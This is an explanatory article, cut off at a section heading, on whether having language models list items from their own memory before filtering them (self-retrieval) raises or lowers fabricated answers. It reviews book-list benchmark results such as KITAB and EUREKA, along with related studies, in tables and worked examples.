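# Self-retrieval by language models: does generating their own context reduce or increase fabrication?

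## What it means for a model to retrieve from its own memory

Large language models' wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones, and some contain invented people, facts or publications. A common remedy is external retrieval, in which software fetches passages from a search engine or database and gives them to the model along with the question. In self-retrieval, the prompt instead asks the model to write down relevant items, facts or passages from its own memory. The model then answers from that text, which is called self-generated context. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes answers more or less reliable, partly because they compare different things.

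### One request, three ways of answering

*KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of about 13,000 queries on authors and their books. Its example is a request for all the books by the American novelist Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Three of her novels fit: *The Bluest Eye* (1970), *Sula* (1973) and *Song of Solomon* (1977). The paper's prompts show three ways of handling this request.

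The model can answer directly. The prompt gives Morrison's name and year of birth, states the condition on dates and asks for the list. Even this simple prompt tells the model to think step by step and to give a reason of a sentence or two before each title. When the model writes its first title, the text it can draw on (the context) consists of the request and one reason. By the second title, the context also includes the first title.

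The model can also list everything before choosing. This is list-then-filter prompting, the form self-retrieval takes when the answer is itself a list. Here the prompt has the model list all of Morrison's books under the heading "All Books" and then, under "Final Output", select those that meet the condition. While it writes the first list, the model reads the request and the titles it has already written. While it writes the second, it reads the request and the whole first list, which nobody has checked.

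In the remaining version, the researchers supply the list. They compiled a list of each author's books from public catalogues, mainly Open Library, and pasted it into the prompt with the publication dates. The model's task is to pick out the titles that qualify.

Only the pasted list can add a fact about Morrison's books that the model could not have produced by itself. To state this formally, let q be the question, d a text about it and a the answer. The probability of an answer is p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) · p(d | q), summed over the possible texts d. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for a method in which the model writes a background document and then reads it. In self-retrieval, one model usually supplies both factors, whereas in external retrieval a search engine or a catalogue determines d and the model supplies only p(a | d, q).

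The pasted list also differs from the model's own in that it includes dates. The prompt for the self-written list calls only for titles, so the model still has to recall when each book came out when it filters the list. A comparison between the two therefore tests the effect of supplying dates as well as the effect of where the titles came from.

### Why the model's own text counts as input

A language model works with tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The network takes the whole context and returns a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, until a special token ends the response.

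So when the model starts on "Final Output", it processes its own "All Books" list much as it would a list the user had pasted in. The network converts both into the same kind of numerical vectors and passes them through the same layers. Chat software inserts markers that show where the user's text begins, which partly indicate where a passage came from. But no marker distinguishes a title that appeared thousands of times in the training data from one that was merely a likely string of words. Search results also reach the model as text in the context.

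This loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from those weights alone, and "memory" is a loose word for it. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record, a language model produces a continuation whether or not it has the information. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes the model as predicting plausible continuations "rather than retrieving verified facts". The library metaphor goes back at least to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for tests in which a model gets a question and no accompanying text. The Morrison request is closed-book whether the model answers directly or lists all the books first.

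Writing the list might help, even though it adds no information from outside, because a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it in response to a particular wording. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π in a closed-book exam. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may well have memorised 3.14159 26535, and can write that down and count. A year earlier, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) had separated the difficulty of remembering a fact from that of answering with it once remembered, and had suggested asking models to recall relevant knowledge explicitly.

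*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) argues that when a fact can't be inferred from a general pattern, such as a particular person's birthday, further computation by a fixed model only processes what the model already contains and can't add information about the true answer. If the weights hold no trace of *Sula*, the model will produce the title only by luck, however many titles it lists. A pasted list can supply the title, but it can also supply a wrong one, since the catalogue or web page it came from may contain errors.

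Self-retrieval overlaps with chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Chain of thought became popular for arithmetic and logic problems, where the text works through the steps. Abdin and colleagues treat listing all the books first as a more advanced chain of thought. Sun and colleagues distinguish recitation, which gives a passage about the question, from chain of thought, which gives the rationale for an answer. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering whether or not the prompt asks for one. Such a model may list candidate titles without being asked, in which case its "direct" answer already includes some self-retrieval.

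### Four ways for a list to go wrong

Suppose the answer to the Morrison request includes *The Orchard at Lorain*. Morrison was born in Lorain, Ohio, and the title sounds possible, but there is no such book, so the item is fabricated.

*Humboldt's Gift* would be a different mistake. It is a real novel from 1975, but Saul Bellow wrote it. *Tar Baby* is by Morrison but appeared in 1981, so it breaks the date constraint. The answer might also leave out *Sula*, which is harder to catch because the reader has no suspicious title to look up.

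Abdin and colleagues count both invented titles and other authors' books as irrelevant items. Their program compares each listed title with the author's known books, allowing for small differences in wording, and marks any title without a match as irrelevant. They avoid calling these items hallucinations because proving that a book does not exist would require a list of every book ever written. The label "irrelevant" can also be wrong, since a catalogue may lack a book that the author did write. In the Morrison request, for example, whether *The Black Book* (1974), a scrapbook of African-American history that Morrison compiled, counts as a match depends on how the reference list treats compilers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly warns that a short answer that doesn't match the reference may be a valid answer under another name.

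Giving the model a complete list from an outside source protects against some of these failures. The model would have to depart from the list to name an invented book or one of Bellow's, but it can still filter the list badly. In one example from Abdin and colleagues, GPT-4 had a full list of Gabriel García Márquez's books and had to find the titles that end in the letter a. It wrongly returned *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, and missed *Love in the Time of Cholera*.

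*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also draws on a standard distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions supplied. Self-retrieval can produce an answer that is faithful to the context but false, as when the model lists *The Orchard at Lorain* with a date of 1976 and then repeats that entry in its final answer.

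### What the measures count

For a list, precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Here, an item is correct if Morrison wrote it and it falls within the requested dates. Completeness, which most of the literature calls recall, is the share of all correct items that appear in the answer. The table shows scores for three hypothetical answers to the Morrison request, measured against the three novels that fit.

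| Answer | Precision | Completeness | Irrelevant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Song of Solomon* | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| *The Bluest Eye*, *Sula*, *Tar Baby* | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| *The Bluest Eye*, *Sula*, *Song of Solomon*, *Tar Baby*, *Humboldt's Gift*, *The Orchard at Lorain* | 50% | 100% | 33% |

The longest answer is the only complete one, but it also has the lowest precision and the only invented book. Someone who wants a starting point for a search might prefer it, but someone who plans to print the list would not. Abdin and colleagues also use a stricter measure, "all correct", which requires an answer to include every correct item and no incorrect ones. None of the three answers meets it.

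For questions with a single answer, such as the year *Sula* came out, researchers sort whole responses instead of items. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, and abstention is the share it declines to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues use these definitions, under which the three shares add up to 100%.

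Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how often a model fabricates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoreboards based on accuracy favour such a model because guessing can earn credit that abstaining can't.

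Papers also define hallucination differently, so their hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention towards accuracy and defines a hallucination as an answer given when the model should have abstained. Read literally, this definition excludes a wrong answer to a question the model had good reason to attempt, which Zhao and colleagues would count as a hallucination.

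When asked for a list, a model can leave out one doubtful title and keep the rest, which protects precision at some risk to completeness. On a single-answer question, it has to either answer or abstain. For about 8% of the single-condition queries in *KITAB*, the right answer is an empty list because none of the author's known books meets the condition.

### The question, stated precisely

Whether self-retrieval reduces fabrication depends on what it is compared with. The natural comparison is with the same model answering the same question directly, since that isolates the effect of writing the extra text. Comparing it with a list from an outside source tests whether the model's memory can replace that source. A method could easily fabricate less than direct answering does and still fabricate more than the same model given the outside list. With a reasoning model, even the direct answer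 needs checking, because the hidden text the model writes first may include a list of its own.

The kind of question also matters. To list every book that meets a condition, the model must produce many titles and stop at the right point, and each additional title is another chance to invent one. A question about a date requires only one fact, and recalling related facts may help the model retrieve it. Results for one kind of question may therefore not apply to the other, just as results for famous novelists may not apply to obscure ones.

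Strictly, the fabrication rate is the share of listed items that do not exist or, for questions with a single answer, the share of questions that get an invented reply. Researchers seldom measure exactly this. The book-list experiments report irrelevant items, which include real books by other people, and single-answer tests report all wrong answers. Readers also need a measure of completeness or accuracy to interpret either figure, because a model can always invent less by answering less.

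## Listing everything first and then filtering

The main evidence that self-retrieval can increase fabrication comes from *KITAB*, the set of book queries that includes the Toni Morrison request. In 2023, Abdin and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same queries under each of the three prompts. Both models named a larger share of irrelevant books when they listed the author's works first. These models are now several generations old, and a 2024 repeat with nine models gave a more mixed result. In that repeat, every model also named more of the correct books when it listed the works first.

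### How the queries and the scoring work

Abdin and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 writers from WikiData, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They dropped writers born before 1850 and those with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works on their profile, then kept those who still had at least five books in Open Library after cleaning. This left 599 authors, and they added 12 well-known ones as a check on the data, for a total of 611. Most of the people in the random sample are much less famous than Morrison, and we could learn little about them from results for famous novelists alone.

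Every query names an author and adds one or two conditions on the books. Four of the eight types of condition concern the title's first letter, its last letter, its number of words, and the years in which the book was first published. The other four require that the title contain a person's name, contain no person's name, contain a city's name, or contain no city's name. Of the 12,989 queries, 8,239 have one condition and 4,750 have two. Publication years account for 3,043 of the single-condition queries.

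The conditions differ greatly in how much they exclude. Abdin and colleagues measure this as κ = 1 − S/N, where N is the number of books by the author and S is the number that meet the condition. The average κ is 0.92 for titles with a city name and 0.08 for titles without one. For an author of 25 books, those averages correspond to 2 and 23 correct answers, so asking for titles without a city name is close to asking for the whole bibliography.

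The scoring program matches a title to one of the author's known books if one title contains the other, or if the two are at least 80% alike by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. Several versions of one real title count as a single book. For word-count conditions, the program also allows an error of one word. Matched titles are counted as satisfying or breaking the condition, and unmatched titles as irrelevant, so the three shares add up to 100% for each answer. Abdin and colleagues then average the shares over the queries, which gives an answer with two titles the same weight as an answer with twenty.

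These rules mostly favour the model. An invented novel called *Sula Returns* would count as *Sula* because it contains the real title. But the rules merge different spellings of a real title into one correct item and count each unmatched title separately, so ten unmatched sequels would add ten irrelevant items.

Gaps in the catalogue also slightly inflate the irrelevant share. Abdin and colleagues searched the web for the titles the program had rejected in 200 queries per model. At least one rejected title was a real book by the author in 5% of the GPT-4 queries and 6% of the GPT-3.5 queries. These are shares of queries, not titles, so the effect on the averages is smaller.

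### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Abdin and colleagues presented the work in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The table gives their results, in per cent, for queries with one condition. "Own list" is the list-then-filter prompt, and "supplied list" is the prompt with the catalogue's list pasted in.

| Model and prompt | Irrelevant | Satisfies the condition | Breaks the condition | Completeness | Fully correct answers |
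|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 26 | 51 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-4, own list | 33 | 49 | 19 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-4, supplied list | 0 | 78 | 21 | 70 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 20 | 44 | 36 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, own list | 44 | 26 | 30 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, supplied list | 0 | 68 | 32 | 47 | 15 |

For GPT-3.5, listing first was simply worse. The irrelevant share more than doubled, completeness stayed where it was, and fully correct answers became rarer.

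GPT-4's results were more mixed. Its share of irrelevant titles rose by seven points, but its completeness rose by two and the share of titles that broke the condition fell by five. Among the titles that the author really wrote, about 68% met the condition in direct answers and about 72% did after listing. (For GPT-3.5, this figure fell from 55% to 46%.) So GPT-4 seems to have filtered slightly better after writing out the list, but the list contained more wrong titles. The initial lists had an even higher share of wrong titles than the final answers, so filtering did remove some, but not enough to bring the share down to that of direct answers.

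Both models gave a larger share of irrelevant titles when the prompt asked for all of an author's books than when it asked only for those that met a condition. This seems to be a problem for list-then-filter prompting, which begins by asking for the full list.

The supplied list almost eliminated irrelevant titles, yet GPT-4 still missed 30% of the right books and got fewer than a third of the answers fully right, partly because the models judged some conditions poorly. When Abdin and colleagues separately gave the models one title at a time and asked whether it met the condition, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases. It was always right about publication years, which the prompt supplied, but only 58% of the time about word counts and 56% about city names, where guessing would give about 50%. A model working from its own list has the same weakness, so it would still get many answers wrong even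 if the list were flawless.

Abdin and colleagues didn't test list-then-filter prompting on queries with two conditions. Direct answers were worse on those queries, with GPT-4's irrelevant share at 31% and its completeness at about 12%. A written list might help more when there is more to check, or it might do more harm.

### The effect depends on the condition

The results vary widely around these averages. The next table shows how the irrelevant share changed from the direct prompt to the model's own list, along with GPT-4's completeness, in per cent.

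| Condition on the title or book | GPT-4, irrelevant | GPT-4, completeness | GPT-3.5, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a given letter | 41 → 36 | 29 → 31 | 33 → 47 |
| Ends with a given letter | 23 → 38 | 15 → 17 | 18 → 42 |
| Has a given number of words | 21 → 33 | 7 → 9 | 17 → 43 |
| Contains a person's name | 36 → 39 | 16 → 19 | 30 → 46 |
| Contains no person's name | 32 → 36 | 25 → 31 | 26 → 48 |
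| Contains a city's name | 12 → 46 | 33 → 26 | 21 → 52 |
| Contains no city's name | 36 → 34 | 31 → 32 | 23 → 48 |
| First published in given years | 21 → 27 | 31 → 34 | 17 → 41 |

GPT-4 did much worse on city names, where its share of irrelevant titles nearly quadrupled, its completeness fell, and its fully correct answers dropped from 31% to 20%. It improved on every measure for starting letters, with fewer irrelevant titles, higher completeness, and a rise in fully correct answers from 11% to 17%. GPT-3.5's share of irrelevant titles rose for all eight types, by at least 14 points.

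Without the city queries, GPT-4 still shows a rise of about six points across the other seven types, weighted by their number of queries, so the city queries alone don't explain its overall increase.

In the table, the irrelevant share varies less across conditions when the model lists the books first, a pattern Abdin and colleagues don't remark on. GPT-4's share runs from 12% to 41% with the direct prompt and from 27% to 46% with its own list. GPT-3.5's runs from 17% to 33% with the direct prompt and from 41% to 52% after listing. One plausible reason is that a direct answer is a different task for each condition, whereas listing an author's books is roughly the same task whatever condition follows. If so, how much listing first hurts depends largely on how well the model did with the direct prompt. For GPT-4, listing first could do the most harm on city names, where its direct answers contained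 the fewest irrelevant titles, and the most good on starting letters, where they contained the most.

Abdin and colleagues also estimated each author's fame from the number of websites linked to their WikiData page. GPT-4's irrelevant share was high for authors with up to ten links and lower for those with more. Beyond that point, greater fame didn't clearly reduce the irrelevant share further or reliably raise completeness.

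### The repeat with nine models

A year later, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the three prompts on nine newer models in *EUREKA*, a broad evaluation at Microsoft Research. Their results for queries with one condition give a better idea of how general the effect was. Each cell shows the change, in per cent, from the direct prompt to the model's own list.

| Model | Irrelevant | Satisfies the condition | Completeness | Fully correct answers |
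|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 → 20.9 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 20.6 → 24.7 | 3.6 → 4.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.5 → 23.0 | 50.5 → 48.5 | 18.7 → 23.6 | 2.7 → 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.7 → 37.3 | 41.3 → 38.0 | 9.8 → 17.6 | 1.2 → 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6 → 25.8 | 53.7 → 49.3 | 20.3 → 24.6 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| GPT-4 1106 Preview | 24.5 → 32.1 | 47.0 → 43.4 | 23.3 → 25.6 | 2.1 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.5 → 21.5 | 54.9 → 56.4 | 16.8 → 21.2 | 3.3 → 4.0 |
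| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.2 → 25.7 | 44.2 → 48.0 | 16.0 → 16.1 | 2.6 → 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8 → 43.1 | 37.4 → 37.1 | 15.0 → 16.8 | 1.8 → 2.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 36.3 → 34.9 | 17.6 → 19.5 | 2.2 → 2.6 |

The irrelevant share rose in six models and fell in three: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B. The text of *EUREKA* is a little less precise and treats the whole Llama family as an exception. This may be partly due to a labelling error, since the original table has two rows called "Llama 3.1 70B". The row with the higher irrelevant share is almost certainly Llama 3 70B, which Balachandran and colleagues also tested and which occupies the same place in their table for two conditions. That model's irrelevant share rose slightly.

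The GPT-4 result held up well. GPT-4 1106 Preview went from 24.5% to 32.1%, close to the 26% and 33% of the year before.

Completeness rose in all nine models, although Llama 3.1 70B gained only a tenth of a point. The share of fully correct answers also rose in all nine but stayed below 5%. On average, completeness rose by about three and a half points and the irrelevant share by about two. These results make it hard to call listing first a bad idea in general, but it is one for someone who wants few false titles and is using Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4 1106 Preview.

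Balachandran and colleagues ran 130 of the queries three times to see how much the answers varied. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters gave the same scores each time, while for Gemini 1.5 Pro the irrelevant share on a single query had an average standard error of six points. This variation largely cancels out over thousands of queries, so Gemini's rise of 7.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. Changes of a point or so, like those for Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might still reverse if the prompt were reworded.

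Balachandran and colleagues don't explain why three models behaved differently. Size doesn't obviously explain it, because Llama 3.1 70B improved more than the much larger model in the same family. Age may be part of the reason. For all three developers with both an older and a newer model in the test, listing first did less harm, or more good, in the newer one. Claude went from a rise of 2.5 points in Claude 3 Opus to a fall of 1.5 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 70-billion-parameter Llama went from a rise of 1.3 to a fall of 5.5. For OpenAI's models, the rise shrank from 7.6 points to 5.2. Three pairs are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2023 result still holds.

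### More right titles and a larger share of wrong ones

An answer can become more complete and less accurate at once. An invented novelist, Ada Renn, published ten books in the 1990s. When asked directly for these books, a model names three of them and one she never wrote, so the irrelevant share is 25% and completeness is 30%. With list-then-filter prompting, the model names five of her books and three that aren't hers, which raises the irrelevant share to 37.5% and completeness to 50%.

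The longer answer adds two real books and two false ones. Half of the additions are wrong, compared with a quarter of the original four titles, and this pulls the share of wrong titles up. In general, suppose that an answer has n titles, w of them wrong, and that listing first adds Δn titles, Δw of them wrong. The share of wrong titles rises whenever

Δw/Δn > w/n.

A longer answer is more complete if it adds even one correct title. Often a larger share of its titles will also be wrong, because the books that a model recalls most reliably will probably already be in the short answer, so the added ones will be less reliable.

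Gemini 1.5 Pro looks like a real case. Its completeness rose from 9.8% to 17.6%, while the share of its titles that were correct fell from 41.3% to 38.0%. Its answers must therefore have roughly doubled in length, and the number of irrelevant titles per answer must have grown to roughly two and a half times what it was. The same arithmetic makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result somewhat less impressive. Its irrelevant share fell, but its answers seem to have grown by almost a fifth, so a typical answer may well have contained slightly more irrelevant titles than before. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over thousands of queries as if they described a single answer.

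### Where the two prompts differ

The book experiments compare two particular prompts, and the difference between them isn't quite "with a list" against "without a list".

The list-then-filter prompt and the direct prompt both ask for step-by-step thinking and a reason for each final title. Comparing them therefore shows what happened when models that were already giving reasons also had to write out a full list, but not whether chain of thought helps or hurts.

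In the 2023 experiment, Abdin and colleagues also set very different length limits, with 400 tokens for a direct answer, 3,000 for list-then-filter and 1,000 with the supplied list. Since every title comes with a reason, 400 tokens hold perhaps ten titles. A direct answer therefore can't be complete if the author wrote 30 books with no city in the title, and GPT-4 gave practically no fully correct answers to queries of that type. The short limit also stops a run of invented titles early. The higher limit may therefore account for some of the extra completeness and some of the extra irrelevant titles, but Abdin and colleagues report no run with equal limits that would separate its effect from that of listing first. The higher limit alone doesn't explain well the results for titles that contain a city name. An author usually has only a few of these, so a correct direct answer fits easily within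 400 tokens, yet the irrelevant share rose most on these queries.

The list-then-filter prompt states the condition before it tells the model to list all the books, so the model writes its "All Books" list with the condition already in its context. This can bias the list towards titles that fit. A cleaner test would ask for the list in one request and reveal the condition in a later one. Neither Abdin and colleagues nor Balachandran and colleagues report such a test.

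Answers that contain no titles are also a problem, because the share of irrelevant titles in an empty list is undefined and *KITAB* doesn't define how to count it. In the main *EUREKA* table, the irrelevant, satisfying and unsatisfying shares add up to about 100% for every model. In the test of repeated runs by Balachandran and colleagues, they add up to only 82.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is that empty answers count as zeros in the repeated runs but are left out of the main averages.

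If that is right, the main measure leaves out a hard query when the model names no book for it, so the averages for the two prompts may cover different queries. If listing first led a model to answer queries it would otherwise have left empty, those answers would probably be among its worst, and they would raise the irrelevant share even if nothing changed on the other queries. Users would still be worse off, but the cause would be a failure to abstain rather than a worse memory for books.

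Finally, irrelevant items include real books by other people, so fabricated titles may have increased less than irrelevant items did, or in principle not at all, although Abdin and colleagues did come across many titles that they couldn't find in a web search. The experiments support the claim that listing first made most of these models attribute more wrong books to an author, but they don't establish how many of those books exist.

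### Reasoning models on the same queries

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives *KITAB* scores for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and for two reasoning models built on it. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on worked solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a further short phase of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to about 6,000 mathematics problems. The scores are percentages for queries with one condition.

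| Model | Precision, closed-book | Completeness, closed-book | Precision, supplied list | Completeness, supplied list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 8.2 | 88.5 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 23.2 | 4.9 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.6 | 6.3 | 93.6 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini | 37.9 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 20.3 | 84.7 | 69.2 |

Working from memory, both reasoning versions had higher precision than Phi-4 but lower completeness. The extra reinforcement learning recovered only some of the lost completeness. List-then-filter prompting had nearly the opposite effect on most of the models in *EUREKA*, raising completeness and lowering the share of correct titles. What the reasoning models wrote before answering didn't lead them to include more of the right books.

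When the model was given the list, reasoning training improved both measures. This fits the idea that a longer chain of thought helps the model check titles against a condition, which it can do step by step, but helps much less with recalling titles.

The closed-book gain in precision doesn't show that fabrication fell, however. Precision also falls when a title breaks the condition (GPT-4o's scores here equal its satisfaction and completeness scores in *EUREKA*), so better checking alone can raise it. Precision is also low, since almost three quarters of the titles from Phi-4-reasoning-plus were wrong in some way. The comparison is also flawed because Phi-4 ran once at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, while the reasoning versions ran five times at 0.8, which adds randomness. No model in this table received the list-then-filter prompt, so the scores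 can't show whether that prompt would still change anything for a model that already reasons at length.

### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the *KITAB* comparison, including its count of irrelevant items, on models from 2025 or 2026, but two studies are similar enough to be useful.

In *RelationalFactQA*, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, to produce tables of facts from memory. The 696 questions cover subjects such as Nobel Prize winners, airports and chemical elements, and the average answer has 27 rows and five columns. In one version, the model answered the question directly; in another, it filled in a broader table, and ordinary software then applied the question's conditions. The researchers kept asking for more entries until the model returned none, so neither version had the tight limit of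 the direct prompt in *KITAB*.

Fetching the broader table first improved F1, a score that combines precision and completeness, for all nine models when cells were scored individually. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.654 to 0.693 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0.537 to 0.638. Satriani and colleagues report that the two-step method generally improved both precision and completeness. On the stricter score, which required whole rows to be right, six models improved and three got worse, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 0.247 to 0.174. Some of its loss probably comes from questions that combine several tables, which the two-step method couldn't handle. On questions with simple conditions, which most resemble the book queries, GPT-4.1 did very slightly worse with two steps, while Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better.

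This result is more favourable to self-retrieval than the one from the book lists, but the task was easier in two ways. Software did the filtering, which avoided the errors models make when they check conditions. Satriani and colleagues also chose subjects that Wikipedia covers, whereas many authors in *KITAB* are obscure. The method doesn't always list everything first, because the opening prompt could already include the condition. The scores also don't separate invented entries from other mistakes.

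In a small experiment in the same study, Satriani and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to write out more than the question needs. They asked for the 23 footballers in Italy's squad at the 2016 European Championship. GPT-4.1 got all the surnames right when it had to give nothing else. As the researchers added columns for clubs, goals, yellow cards and so on, the score for the surnames fell, reaching 0.516 when the table had 53 columns. In another case, a model gave the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles in a table, but correctly gave 9,224 when asked only that question. Listing everything before filtering can therefore cause errors even on items that the model knows.

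The other study, *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), compares listing with step-by-step reasoning, which the book experiments did not do. It has 4,800 multiple-choice questions that depend on a complete set of items, such as the 88 officially recognised constellations. A question might require the model to sort the whole set into groups and compare their sizes. The researchers tried several prompts on 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Average accuracy on the English questions was as follows:

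| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard question | 31.9 |
| List the candidate items first | 33.3 |
| Think step by step | 34.1 |
| List the candidates and think step by step | 34.4 |
| Correct list supplied | 33.9 |
| Correct list supplied, and think step by step | 46.8 |

Listing candidates added 1.4 points to the standard prompt's score, but only 0.3 points when the model was already thinking step by step. Across the 17 languages in the test, listing had the smallest average effect of any prompt, a gain of 1.8 points. So for these models, writing the items out neither helped nor hurt the final answer much. The correct list was barely more useful by itself, but made a large difference only when the model also reasoned through it.

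The poor quality of the models' own lists helps explain the small gain. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to list the complete sets as a separate task, F1 ranged from 5% to 37%. They also found almost no correlation between how well a model listed a set and whether it answered the related question correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore miss fabrication, since a model can invent half of the constellations it lists and still pick the right option.

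## Why the list contains invented items and why they survive

With list-then-filter prompting, a wrong title normally reaches the final answer only if the model writes it in the "All Books" list and then keeps it when filtering. Abdin and colleagues measured the share of irrelevant titles at both points. For GPT-4, it was 42% in the first list and 33% in the final answer. For GPT-3.5, it was 47% and 44%. When the models answered directly, the share was only 26% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5, so writing the list first raised the share of irrelevant titles and filtering only partly lowered it.

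The size of each drop gives a rough idea of how well the filter separated right titles from wrong ones. Suppose that a model keeps a fraction s_r of the author's real books and a fraction s_w of the irrelevant titles. Filtering then multiplies the ratio of irrelevant to real titles by s_w/s_r. GPT-4's ratio went from 42:58 to 33:67, so s_w/s_r was about 0.68, and a real book was about one and a half times as likely to survive as an irrelevant title. For GPT-3.5, s_w/s_r was about 0.89, so its filter hardly told them apart. (These figures are rough, since they come from averages.)

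### Asking for more titles than the model knows

The request for a full list may lead the model to add items beyond those it knows. The prompt asks for all of an author's books, but doesn't specify how many there are or invite the model to stop when it is unsure.

Suppose a hypothetical novelist, Ivor Tamsin, has written 12 books, and a model knows five of them. Five of the 12 titles contain a person's name, and the model knows two of those. When the user asks directly for titles with a person's name, the model gives these two and one invented title. A third of the answer is invented, and the answer includes only 40% of the titles that qualify.

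When the prompt asks for all the novelist's books first, the model lists the five it knows. The list would be free of errors if it ended there, but published lists of a novelist's works often have more than five titles, so another title may be a more probable continuation than the end of the list. The model adds seven invented titles, which make up 58% of the list. If three of the seven contain a person's name, the final answer has two real titles and three invented ones. Completeness is still 40%, but the invented share of the answer has risen from 33% to 60%.

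The best evidence for this explanation in *KITAB* is that models gave a larger share of irrelevant titles when asked for all of an author's books than when asked only for those that met a condition. A high rate of wrong titles therefore doesn't depend on having a condition that could lead a model to invent a matching title. The comparison isn't perfect, since the prompt without a condition allowed 1,000 tokens instead of 400 and didn't ask for reasons.

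Results for little-known authors are consistent with this. Balachandran and colleagues found that all nine of their models gave many more irrelevant titles for authors with very few linked websites. The share of irrelevant titles dropped steeply as the number of links approached 20, then levelled off. GPT-4o and the two Claude models had the lowest shares for authors with up to ten links. Abdin and colleagues had seen a similar threshold in GPT-4 and conjectured that models memorise an author's works only after the author has appeared several times in the training data. The models in these tests answered directly, without listing first, so the results show that a lack of knowledge leads to wrong titles, but not that listing first makes the problem worse.

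Evidence on the effect of length itself comes from prose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. They split each biography into single factual statements, which an automated system checked against Wikipedia and, where that failed, against Google results. The system judged 94.5% of the statements correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the figure fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

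These averages understate how much worse the added text is. If a 500-word biography repeats the facts of the 100-word version and spreads its facts evenly, the other 400 words have an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice the short biography's 5.5%. For example, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru listed him as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly dated his appointment to 2009.

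Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause. A longer context did not reduce accuracy by itself, since 200 words about a person's career were about as accurate after 400 words on early life as after 100. Accuracy did fall when the model wrote more about one subject. When GPT-4o wrote separate 400-word texts on a person's early life and career, 86.0% of the statements were accurate, compared with 88.3% when it wrote two 400-word texts that each gave 200 words to both subjects. The total length was the same, but the second arrangement needed fewer different facts because the model could repeat facts across the two texts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then has to fall back on less certain details.

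Book lists may well suffer more from this than biographies do. A model can fill out a biography with vague praise, but every line of a list has to be a title, and for an obscure author the model may run out of known titles almost at once. This is an inference, however, because the experiment covered one model and no lists. Accuracy also fell by only a few points, far less than the 24-point rise in GPT-3.5's irrelevant share when it listed books first.

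### Why the inventions are plausible

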